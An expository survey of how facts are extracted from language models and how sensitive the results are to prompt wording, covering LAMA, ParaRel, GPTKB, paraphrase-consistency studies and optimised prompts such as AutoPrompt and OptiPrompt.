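# Prompt sensitivity of knowledge extracted from language models

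## How facts are taken out of a language model

Knowledge extraction from a language model means getting facts out of the model by questioning it, without giving it outside text to consult, and storing the answers in a form that people and programs can search. Researchers do this to learn what a model has retained from its training text, and some hope to build general reference works this way at a fraction of the usual cost. The answers can change with the wording of the question, the order of examples in it, or the settings of the software that picks the words. This is usually called "prompt sensitivity". It matters more for a stored collection of facts than for a single conversation, because whoever consults the collection later usually sees the answers without the questions.

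### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) After "Marie Curie was born in", one would expect a good model to give "Warsaw" a high probability, "Paris" a lower one and "seven" almost none. A neural network first turns the text so far into a list of numbers. A table of learned weights turns that list into one score per word, and a function called softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from the words before it:

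p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The software writes text by picking a word from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again. It can take the most probable word every time or draw words at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable words. The prompt is the text a person supplies at the start.

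A knowledge base holds facts as separate entries that a program can search, count and compare. The entries are commonly triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of Wikidata, a large knowledge base maintained by volunteers, at 1.62 billion statements about 113 million entities. A language model has no such entries. It has probabilities over words, and the procedure that turns these into triples is called the extractor. The extractor consists of prompts and examples, sampling settings, a stopping rule, filters and rules for merging duplicates. A design choice is any setting that the builder could reasonably have chosen differently.

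### LAMA and the fill-in-the-blank test

The idea of treating a language model as a knowledge base goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They built a test called LAMA ("language model analysis") from some 50,000 facts in existing sources. For most of the relations, they wrote a sentence template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank turns the template into a cloze prompt, a kind of test that the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces to work by Taylor in 1953. Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly. In their main measure, the correct word had to rank first among about 21,000 candidates, the words that all the tested models had in common.

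The best of those models was BERT-large, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. On 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, it ranked the right word first 32.3 per cent of the time. A conventional program that reads sentences and extracts triples from them scored 33.8 per cent, but the researchers had helped it by supplying sentences that they expected to state the facts and by giving it credit for the right object even where it had mistaken the subject. Without that credit it scored 6.1 per cent. LAMA's main result was that BERT-large, which nobody had designed as a database, came within two points of a purpose-built system.

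BERT-large's score varied widely by type of relation. It was 74.5 per cent on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", and 24.3 per cent on relations where many subjects go with many objects. A baseline that used no language model scored 22.0 per cent by offering the same words for every subject, ranked by how often they occur as answers to the relation.

Whether a model is credited with knowing a fact can depend on the scoring rule. When asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence log probabilities that both round to −1.8 (about 17 per cent each, if the logarithms are natural), with Naples just behind. Rome ranked slightly higher, but the answer key has Florence, so under the rule BERT-large is counted as not knowing where Conti was born. For "English bulldog is a subclass of", its top answer by a wide margin was "dogs". The key has "dog",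 so a strict match counts that as a failure too.

Petroni and colleagues allowed only single-token answers, because longer ones would have added more settings to tune. They also reported that for some relations another template worked better, or worse, than the one they had used. They argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on the model's knowledge, since a better prompt might reveal more. This argument holds if a poor template can only hide knowledge, but it is weaker if a template can also make the right answer likely for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together. The 2021 review listed findings that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to the prompts, and that BERT could predict some answers from surface cues.

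Cloze testing has since moved beyond filling a single blank. BEAR, the framework used in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), writes a complete statement for each candidate answer, adds up the log probabilities of the words in each statement, and compares the totals. For the triple (Balach Marri, died in, Afghanistan), one of the wrong statements gives Iran as the place of death. Scoring whole statements lets the test cover both BERT-style models and models that predict the next word. However, the test's builder must also choose the wrong answers, and some sets make the test easier than others.

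### Checking a list and asking for one

LAMA and its successors test a model on facts that the experimenter already holds. This makes the answers easy to mark and is a sensible way to measure how many of those facts a model can complete, but it cannot uncover facts that the experimenter did not think to ask about. *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2021) assembled models' answers to LAMA's prompts into graphs of linked facts, but the questions still came from LAMA's list.

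Hu and colleagues call the problem "availability bias", a term they borrow from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They instead give the model a subject, ask for whatever triples it can supply, and then ask about the new names in its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the model they questioned, returned a good deal about art periods and people's hobbies, which they say existing knowledge bases do not cover. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 million triples from the later model GPT-4.1, about two thousand times the size of LAMA.

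Free listing has no answer key, and it moves several decisions from the list of questions into the extractor. One is how many facts the model should give about each subject. Hu and colleagues found that without guidance the model gave roughly as many for an obscure subject as for Einstein, so they wrote into the prompt that the number should depend on how well known the subject is. This instruction is reasonable, but it means the builders helped decide how much the knowledge base contains about each subject.

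### One fact, step by step

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) ran a free-listing procedure on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* describes it in enough detail to follow a single fact through it. Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw can serve as an example, since she was one of the twenty entities they used to settle their design choices.

**Choosing the relation.** The procedure starts with only a name and has to find which relations apply to it. The prompt shows the model seven Wikidata entities, each with a list of its relations. The painter René Magritte, for example, has place of birth, spouse, field of work and a dozen more. The prompt ends with "Marie Curie", and the model continues the pattern by listing relations for her, ideally including place of birth. The builder chooses the seven examples, and a set of painters will presumably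 prompt different relations than a set of towns. LAMA doesn't have this step because the builder picks the relations directly.

**Writing the prompt.** A second prompt gives eight worked examples, each pairing a subject and a relation with the answer (Monte Cremasco and "country", with the answer Italy), and ends with Marie Curie and "place of birth". Since a model may respond better to one phrasing than to another, the procedure also has the model generate other names for the subject and the relation, and repeats the question with each. Whoever builds the prompt chooses the number, content and order of the examples, and even the punctuation between them.

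Cohen and colleagues tried two ways of generating an answer. One takes the most probable word at every step. The other samples three answers at a temperature of 0.8, and these can differ, for example Warsaw twice and Paris once. LAMA generates no text and instead reads the model's probabilities at the blank.

The language model returns a string, which a program parses into objects. Some relations have several objects, so the examples in the prompt separate them with a hash sign and the program splits the string there. Researchers also have to decide beforehand whether the object in an answer like "Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire" is the whole phrase or just the city.

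The procedure uses two filters to decide which answers to accept. First, it keeps an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it, so it discards Warsaw if only "place of birth" produced that answer. Second, it encourages the model to answer "Don't know". To do this, Cohen and colleagues found questions that GPT-3 got wrong and put them into the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer. Five of the prompt's ten examples are such questions, including one about the birthplace of Ferydoon Zandi.

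Whether this second filter is useful depends on the purpose of the knowledge base. A reliable reference work should leave out probable errors. But if the builder wants to record what the model holds, errors included, a prompt made from the model's known mistakes removes some of that information. Cohen and colleagues wanted both an accurate graph and a view of the model's gaps and mistakes, and here the two aims conflict.

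Before adding the triple to the knowledge base, the program removes near-duplicates. It compares two triples by their F1 score, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, and drops one if the score is above 0.85. Counting whole words, (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw) and the same triple with "Warsaw Poland" score 0.92, so the program drops one. If the second triple has the Polish spelling "Warszawa" instead, the score is 0.83, so the program keeps both and the knowledge base lists two birthplaces for Marie Curie.

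Across 140 test entities, 82 to 92 per cent of the facts that passed the filters were correct, depending on the variant of the procedure. Cohen and colleagues could not rely on Wikidata to check the facts, because it lacked many true ones that GPT-3 had supplied. They checked part of the output by hand and the rest by looking for each object in the results of a Google search. No comparable check exists for the output that the filters removed.

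### Two readings of the result

One way to understand a knowledge base made like this is as a record of the model. On this view, the facts were already in the weights in some form, and the extractor brought them out. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) makes the most ambitious case for this view, proposing large human-readable approximations of language models as a way to analyse and audit them. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats GPTKB v1.5 as evidence of what GPT-4.1 knows or believes.

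An extracted knowledge base may mostly reflect the choices of whoever extracted it. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that places the painter Anne Redpath's death in Edinburgh when the prompt uses the phrase "pass away" and in London when it uses the verb "end". They conclude that scores on factual benchmarks do not measure true factual knowledge. The city recorded in a knowledge base built from this model would likewise depend on the verb the builder chose. Hu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations, writing that the wording of prompts influences the responses and hence the resulting knowledge base.

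"Extracted belief" is a more neutral term than "knowledge". It means a statement that the model affirms when asked, whether true or false, and it implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. Cohen and colleagues similarly count a statement by the model as a belief and a true belief as knowledge. Hu and colleagues would accept "belief base" as a name for what they built. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares the definitions of knowledge that philosophers use.

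In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) make the disagreement testable by asking how much of the output stays the same when the design choices change. If the knowledge base records the model's knowledge, it should contain much the same facts when a second builder uses other reasonable settings, or when the first builder repeats the run with every setting unchanged. If it is a product of the extractor, its contents should change with the settings.

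Neither agreement nor disagreement between two extractors is conclusive on its own. They may return different triples because each has drawn on a different part of one large store of facts, in which case pooling the outputs gives a fuller record. They may also agree because their prompts favour the same answer whatever the subject. It is more informative when two outputs give incompatible answers about the same subject and relation, as with Edinburgh and London, or when an answer stays the same across very different prompts.

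## Rewording the question

Anyone who extracts facts has to settle on a wording for each relation, and other wordings would usually have done as well. Paraphrase consistency measures how much depends on that choice. It is the share of pairs of equivalent prompts to which a model gives the same answer. With n wordings of a question there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

paraphrase consistency = (number of pairs that agree) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

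Suppose someone asks a model in four ways where a painter was born, and the answers are Paris, Paris, Lyon and Paris. These answers form six pairs. The three pairs of Paris answers agree, and the three pairs that include Lyon do not. Consistency, the share of pairs that agree, is therefore 50 per cent, even though three quarters of the answers were Paris. If nine of ten answers were the same, 36 of the 45 pairs would agree, or 80 per cent.

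For a knowledge base, the figure is the chance that two builders who pick different wordings at random would record the same birthplace. It does not measure whether the birthplace is right. A model that answered Lyon all four times would score 100 per cent, even if prompt bias made it answer Lyon for every painter.

### ParaRel

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, the test that made this measure standard. It has 328 sentence templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, nearly nine per relation. The researchers began with LAMA's template for each relation and added others from an earlier automatic collection, from Wikipedia sentences and from their own knowledge of English. Two more experts then reviewed every template. Graduate students who were shown 156 pairs of templates accepted 95.5 per cent as paraphrases.

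They measured consistency only on the 31 relations where each subject has one right object, because with other relations two different answers can both be right, as when a model names two neighbours of Greece. They also made the task easier by limiting the model's choices to objects that occur with the relation, so that it could not answer a question about a birthplace with "hospital".

BERT-large, LAMA's best model, reached a consistency of 61.1 per cent, the highest of the seven models tested. Its consistency varied by relation, from 92 per cent for "capital of" to 44 per cent for "owned by". For Adriaan Pauw, who was born in Amsterdam, BERT-large gave Amsterdam after "was born in", but Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg in the template "is a ___-born person".

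This instability makes it hard to measure BERT-large's factual knowledge with a single number. The model gave the right object on LAMA's wording for 48.1 per cent of facts, on at least one wording for 65.7 per cent, and on every wording for 29.5 per cent. It was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2 per cent) than on those it never got right (48.1 per cent). This fits the idea that wording matters most for facts about which the model has little information.

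Consistency is a poor target by itself, as one of their experiments shows. They trained the smaller BERT-base further to give similar probabilities over the candidate answers when a prompt was paraphrased, while continuing its ordinary gap-filling training. Consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 per cent and accuracy from 45.6 to 47.4 per cent. When they left out the gap-filling, consistency rose to 80.8 per cent but accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent.

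Hagström and colleagues later cleaned ParaRel of ambiguous entries, such as a games console listed once as a Sony product and once as a Nintendo product. They then tested Meta's 2023 LLaMA models on the cleaned version. Consistency was 67 per cent for the model with 7 billion parameters and 71 per cent for the one with 65 billion, a gain of four points for a roughly ninefold increase in size. Atlas, which has only 330 million parameters but looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, reached 74 per cent with the passages and 60 per cent without them. Retrieval is therefore an efficient way to get steadier answers, but it doesn't help to show what the model itself has retained, because the steadiness comes from the outside text.

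Part of the inconsistency came from the test. The candidate birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, and exact matching counts a model as inconsistent if it picks Glasgow for one wording and Scotland for another, even though the two answers are compatible. Some templates also produce odd English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found that both problems affected the measured consistency of every model they tried. They still thought it reasonable to want a model to give the same facts when the phrasing is slightly clumsy.

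### Reworded questions with free answers

All of these models complete sentences, and ParaRel scores them on a closed list of candidates. People now mostly extract knowledge by giving a chat model questions or instructions and reading whatever it writes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way. Four are OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine are open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets are about facts. SimpleQA asks for short answers, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The other two, GSM8K and MATH-500, contain mathematics problems.

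A weakness of earlier work was that a paraphrase might change the question unnoticed. Faghih and colleagues guarded against this in stages. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times, each time with a different hint, such as to reorder the clauses or use a casual tone. A program discarded rewrites that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a separate model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another had to confirm that each version followed from the other. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs by hand and agreed with the automatic procedure on 96.9 per cent of the SimpleQA pairs and 98.0 per cent of the TruthfulQA pairs.

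The models always wrote the most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect their answers. Four of the 13 tested models then marked each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a mark counted only if at least three of them agreed.

Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. On the two factual sets, the average over all wordings and the majority verdict both stayed within 4.2 points of the accuracy on the original wording for every model. Over all four sets, the largest change was 7.3 points. Marks on individual questions were much less stable. The mismatch rate, the share of questions whose mark on the original wording differs from the most common mark over the paraphrases, reached 23 per cent. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on TruthfulQA, accuracy was 16.9 per cent before and after rewording, but the mark changed on 23.1 per cent of the questions.

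Faghih and colleagues measure accuracy across the rewordings in three ways. "Latent" capability is the share of questions a model gets right on at least one wording, and "reliable" capability is the share it gets right on every wording. Average accuracy over the wordings lies between them. GPT-4.1's results are the most relevant here because Hu and colleagues extracted *GPTKB v1.5* from that model.

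| GPT-4.1, per cent of questions | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 38.3 | 76.3 |
| Right on average over the wordings | 37.4 | 73.7 |
| Right by majority verdict | 38.4 | 75.1 |
| Right on at least one wording | 49.2 | 85.7 |
| Right on every wording | 25.0 | 58.5 |
| Original mark differs from majority mark | 13.9 | 9.1 |

The SimpleQA column shows that average accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change. GPT-4.1's results cover 1,040 questions. About 45 were correct on the original wording but not under the majority verdict, and about 46 changed the other way, for a net change of one question. Another 54 or so moved between incorrect and not attempted, which doesn't affect accuracy. These changes cancel out in a measure of GPT-4.1's overall accuracy, but not in a knowledge base, where each question becomes an entry and getting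 one painter's birthplace right doesn't correct an error about another's.

About a quarter of the SimpleQA questions were answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly or not at all under others. A builder who used one wording per relation would have got some of these questions right and missed the rest, with no sign of which were right.

### What the marks leave out

The mismatch rate compares the marks that answers receive, whereas paraphrase consistency compares the answers themselves, so a model can look steady on either measure and unsteady on the other. If a model places a birth in Lyon on one wording and in Bordeaux on another, and both are wrong, both answers are marked incorrect and the mismatch rate does not count the change. GPT-4.1-mini has a mismatch rate of 6.9 per cent on SimpleQA, which makes it look twice as steady as GPT-4.1, but about 80 per cent of its answers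 there are wrong and it seldom declines to answer. Its wrong answers may vary a good deal without affecting the rate.

For the mathematics sets, Faghih and colleagues also counted different wrong numbers as different answers, which gives some idea of how much instability the mismatch rate hides. On GSM8K, this stricter count raised the chance that two wordings disagree from 17 to 29 per cent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For GPT-4.1, which makes few mistakes on those problems, the chance rose only from 8 to 10 per cent. They give no such count for SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 gets half of the questions wrong. A knowledge base stores wrong objects as well as right ones, so its contents are probably less stable than the mismatch rate suggests.

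Rewording a question can change a model's mark without changing its knowledge. The study's most quoted figure is that up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets receive conflicting marks. On SimpleQA, that peak comes from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, which answered at least one wording correctly for only 2.4 per cent of the questions. Nearly all its conflicts must therefore be between wrong answers and refusals. These conflicts still matter to anyone building a knowledge base, because a wrong answer adds a false triple where a refusal would leave a gap, but they reflect changes in whether the model answers more than changes in its knowledge. The peaks on TruthfulQA and GSM8K also come from Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

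The published shares of conflicting sets may be too low. GPT-4.1 was right on at least one wording for 85.7 per cent of TruthfulQA questions and on every wording for 58.5 per cent, so at least 27 per cent of the sets must mix right answers with others. The study reports conflicting marks in 21.0 per cent of sets, but its separate rates for questions first answered rightly and wrongly imply about 30 per cent. The mismatch rate is safer to rely on.

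Faulty paraphrases have the opposite effect. If three in a hundred paraphrases change the question, and each question has eight paraphrases (about the average that survived the filters on GSM8K), then roughly a fifth of the sets contain at least one that does. Many of those slightly altered questions will still have the same answer, but faulty paraphrases can distort measures that depend on a single odd result, such as being right on every wording. They affect the majority verdict much less. When Faghih and colleagues required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K paraphrases as well, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent, while the weaker models' rates stayed about the same.

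The newest models the study tested on factual questions date from spring 2025, so its results don't establish how the models of 2026 behave. Its trends suggest some improvement. Among the Qwen3 models on TruthfulQA, the mismatch rate fell from 23.1 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 13.7 per cent at 32 billion, and GPT-4.1 was steadier than GPT-4o on both factual sets. Letting the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do, also reduced mismatches on average over the four sets. But on SimpleQA the three largest became less steady when they reasoned. The mismatch rate of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 15.0 to 20.5 per cent, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same questions. Reasoning can correct a slip in a calculation, but it is less clear how it would help a model recall an obscure date that it has barely retained.

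### Does one right answer show knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues argue that a single correct answer is strong evidence that the model contains the fact, because there are so many possible answers. If a model contained only the information that the capital of France is a city, it would be unlikely to produce "Paris" by luck from among thousands of cities.

This would be convincing if a model that lacked a fact guessed evenly among all cities. It is more likely to guess among a few plausible ones. BERT-large, as Petroni and colleagues found, gave Rome and Florence about the same probability as the birthplace of an Italian composer. Someone who could narrow a year of birth to two decades would be right one time in twenty. If each wording gives a separate chance g of a lucky guess, the chance of at least one success in n wordings is:

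1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one of eight paraphrases for 20.4 per cent of the SimpleQA questions it had first missed. Guessing alone would produce that figure if the guesses were independent and each had just under a 3 per cent chance of being right. A real model's guesses are not independent, because similar questions tend to produce the same guess, so the chance would have to be higher. Even so, one correct answer in nine attempts is weak evidence that the model knows a particular fact.

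Stronger evidence comes from the 7.2 per cent of initially missed questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly on a majority of the paraphrases. Guesses with a 3 per cent chance of success would almost never produce a majority, so it is fair to conclude that the fact was available to the model and that the original wording happened to be a bad one. On about another 13 per cent, only a minority of the paraphrases succeeded, and it is hard to tell luck from weak knowledge of the fact.

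The "not attempted" mark complicates the inference further. When a paraphrase turns a refusal into a right answer, the model may have had the same leading candidate before and only become more likely to state it. A model that attempts more answers also gives more wrong ones. This seems to explain much of the result when Faghih and colleagues tried to use the latent knowledge by telling each model to write several paraphrases of the question before answering. Six of seven models gave more right answers on a subset of SimpleQA, which the researchers took as partial recovery of the missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but wrong ones rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, so the share of attempted answers that were right fell from 19 to 15 per cent. For GPT-4.1, that share rose slightly, from 44 to 45 per cent.

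A good control would be to ask the original question eight more times, with some randomness in the sampling, and see whether rewording finds more right answers than repetition does. Faghih and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary and did not compare them. Consistent answers under repetition would not prove much by themselves. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all of 30 samples. Accuracy on them fell to 33.8 per cent when the researchers added misleading material to the prompt. This is a harsher test than paraphrase because it gives the model a reason to change its answer, but it shows that a model can answer a question correctly every time under one prompt and still often get it wrong under another.

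The two extremes in GPT-4.1's results correspond roughly to two ways of building a knowledge base. Storing every object that any wording produces would capture nearly all the facts counted as latent, but also every wrong object. Storing an object only when all wordings agree would lose many true facts and still keep any error that the model repeats across every wording. Cohen and colleagues used a rule between these two, requiring two wordings to agree. A builder has no answer key, so right answers that appear for only one wording in nine are of little use unless something else distinguishes them from the wrong ones.

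### The objection about marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from how answers were scored. Many benchmarks search the model's output for the answer with a fixed pattern, which can miss a right answer in an unexpected form, or ignore the output and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. These probabilities can shift with the format of the prompt even when the written answer does not.

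They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and marked the answers both by the traditional rules and with another language model that compared meanings. When they scored by option probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the open models also became far more stable. On a mathematics benchmark, careful rules that recognise equivalent expressions gave results as steady as the judge's, so the instability there came from cruder rules.

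The objection applies in part to ParaRel, which takes its answers from the probabilities of listed candidates and treats Glasgow and Scotland as different answers. It has less force when an extractor works the same way. If a builder fills a knowledge base by taking the most probable candidate, any change in that candidate changes the knowledge base, even if the model would have written more consistent answers when asked.

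Faghih and colleagues largely avoided rigid marking by having models write free answers, which several judges marked for meaning. Considerable instability remained, so rigid marking cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues measured the spread of average accuracy and the ranking of models, and Faghih and colleagues found little change in average accuracy too. The studies also varied different things. Hua and colleagues' templates changed the instructions and answer format but not the question, so they were closer to a change of layout than to a rewording.

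The best comparison is with the part of the 2025 study in which people marked the answers. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73 per cent of the questions got the same mark under every template. Hua and colleagues read this as high agreement, but it also means that the mark changed at least once for more than a quarter of the questions, and automatic marking cannot explain those changes. On SimpleQA, where the model was GPT-4.1-mini, the mark changed for 12 per cent of the questions. In the 2026 study, the same model was right on some wordings but not on others for about 14 per cent of SimpleQA questions. The two figures are close, though the first is a rough estimate based on six questions out of 50. Hua and colleagues' conclusion seems right for benchmark averages, but for single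 facts, which are what a knowledge base contains, their data show about as much instability as the later study.

### Why equivalent prompts come apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause inside the model. As a prompt passes through a model's layers, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. Two equivalent prompts have hidden states that differ by some amount, Δh. If the difference is small, the change in the log probability of a given next word w is approximately the product of Δh and the gradient, which describes how steeply that log probability changes as the hidden state changes. It follows that:

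|log p(w | prompt 1) − log p(w | prompt 2)| ≤ (size of the gradient) × (size of Δh), approximately

If the right-hand side were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give w nearly the same probability. If it is 2, the probabilities may differ by a factor of about seven.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities layer by layer. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, and the limit rose with it. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers move pictures of the same kind of object closer together. They argue that language models never learn to treat equivalent prompts as the same, so the answers can differ. Typing errors moved the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then synonyms.

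The contrast with the image network is weaker than it looks. They computed the image distances after scaling every list of numbers to length one, so none of those distances could exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled lists, so it may partly reflect larger numbers in the later layers. The approximation also holds only for small differences, while the main finding is that the differences become large. Finally, a high upper limit allows the answer to change but does not guarantee that it will. In a more direct test, they forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This supports the idea that the distance matters, although one would expect removing the internal differences between prompts to make their answers more similar.

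Elazar and colleagues had found something similar in BERT-large in 2021. When they grouped the hidden states for ParaRel prompts by similarity, the groups mostly followed the template and, to a lesser extent, the subject. Liu and Chu likewise found that in most of their models, the template explained more of the variation in next-word scores than the question did. But most of their tests were multiple-choice, where the next word is an answer letter with no connection to the subject, and their largest model had 4 billion parameters. It is unclear how far their finding applies to a large model that writes out a birthplace.

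The account helps explain why some facts stay stable when the question is reworded and others do not. A shift in probability changes the written answer only if it makes another candidate the most probable. If a model gives Warsaw 90 per cent and Paris 2, even a sizeable shift leaves Warsaw as the answer, but if Rome and Florence are equally probable, almost any rewording can change which one the model gives. A reader cannot tell these cases apart in a knowledge base that records only the top answer.

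### Changing the language

Translation is the most extreme rewording, since it replaces every word of the question except perhaps the names. The same formula for paraphrase consistency applies, but it is harder to decide which answers are the same, because a program that compares strings counts "Warsaw" and "Warszawa" as a disagreement. The Polish sentence for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" also ends in "Warszawie", so a template that inserts the dictionary form produces ungrammatical Polish. Similarly unidiomatic answers already affected Hagström and colleagues' scores in English.

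A disagreement between languages can also have a different cause from a disagreement between paraphrases. Facts about a minor Polish composer may occur mainly in Polish text, and a model that learned them there may not produce them when asked in English. Asking in both languages would then yield a fuller record. If the two languages instead give different birthplaces for the composer, the builder must resolve the contradiction. ParaRel's templates are all English, and Faghih and colleagues leave other languages to future work, so their figures cannot show whether missing facts or contradictions are more common.

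## Prompts that supply the answer themselves

Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, researchers have looked for the wordings that produce the most correct answers. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups together raised BERT's score on LAMA by more than half this way. The improvement came partly from facts that BERT had retained and partly from the prompts themselves.

### The search for a better prompt

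Petroni and colleagues had argued that LAMA scores are only a lower bound on what a model knows, which is the reason to search for better prompts. A model may have been trained on a sentence that gives Barack Obama's birthplace after "The birth place of Barack Obama is", yet fail to produce it after "Barack Obama was born in". In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to tighten the bound by finding prompts that work better.

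Jiang et al. (2020) mined some candidate prompts from Wikipedia by finding sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and keeping the words that connect the two. They made others by translating a prompt into German and back. They then tried up to 40 candidates per relation on a training set of Wikidata facts that are not in LAMA, and kept the most accurate. BERT-base scored 31.1 per cent with LAMA's own templates, 34.1 per cent with the best single prompt per relation, and 39.6 per cent with a weighted combination of prompts.

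Some of LAMA's templates were clearly poor. Changing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" to "who converted to ___" raised accuracy on religion by 60 points, and changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position" gained 23 points.

But Jiang and colleagues noticed that a few answers dominate some relations (more than half of LAMA's native-language answers, for example, are French). They therefore computed accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, which cuts the score for always guessing a relation's most common answer from 22.0 to 2.2 per cent. On this measure, the best single prompts for BERT-base scored 22.8 per cent, the same as LAMA's templates, so their three-point gain had come from common answers. The combined prompts kept a smaller gain, scoring 26.6 per cent.

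Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up the requirement that a prompt be readable English. Their prompts consist of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. A program improves one trigger at a time, using up to 1,000 training facts per relation. It gives every word w in the vocabulary a score:

score(w) = e(w) · ∇ log p(right answer | prompt)

Here e(w) is the embedding of w, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing the current trigger's embedding would most increase the probability of the right answer. The program tries the highest-scoring words and keeps whichever helps most. For the position a player has in a team, it produced "[S] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [O]". These prompts raised BERT-base to 43.3 per cent.

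OptiPrompt, which Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced, does without words altogether. It puts m lists of numbers, v₁ to vₘ, where the trigger words would be, and adjusts them directly to minimise

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(oᵢ | sᵢ, v₁, …, vₘ)

over n training facts with subjects sᵢ and objects oᵢ. BERT's own weights stay fixed. Each list has 768 numbers, so a prompt with five of them has 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation. The best version started from LAMA's templates and reached 48.6 per cent.

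### What a prompt can learn from its training facts

Shin and colleagues took their result as evidence that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. They preferred prompts to classifiers trained on a model's internal states, because a classifier has its own parameters and can learn the task by itself. Zhong and colleagues pointed out that an optimised prompt can do the same. A thousand facts about the same relation contain patterns that can help a prompt predict LAMA's answers. Researchers had assumed that a prompt could not learn these answers from other facts, because one fact does not reveal another. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence, for example, does not help you work out where John Donne was born.

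Two simple programs, neither containing a language model, were fitted to AutoPrompt's training facts to test how well these patterns predict the answers. One learned only the most common answer for each relation and got 17.3 per cent of LAMA right. The other also counted which words in a subject's name go with which answers, and got 24.6 per cent. It could learn that a subject with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, or that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

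They then ran the prompt search on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. This network had not been trained on text, so any correct answer must come from the facts used to train the prompt. OptiPrompt still answered 19.9 per cent of a subset of LAMA correctly with the random network, compared with 50.8 per cent with the real BERT-base. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation.

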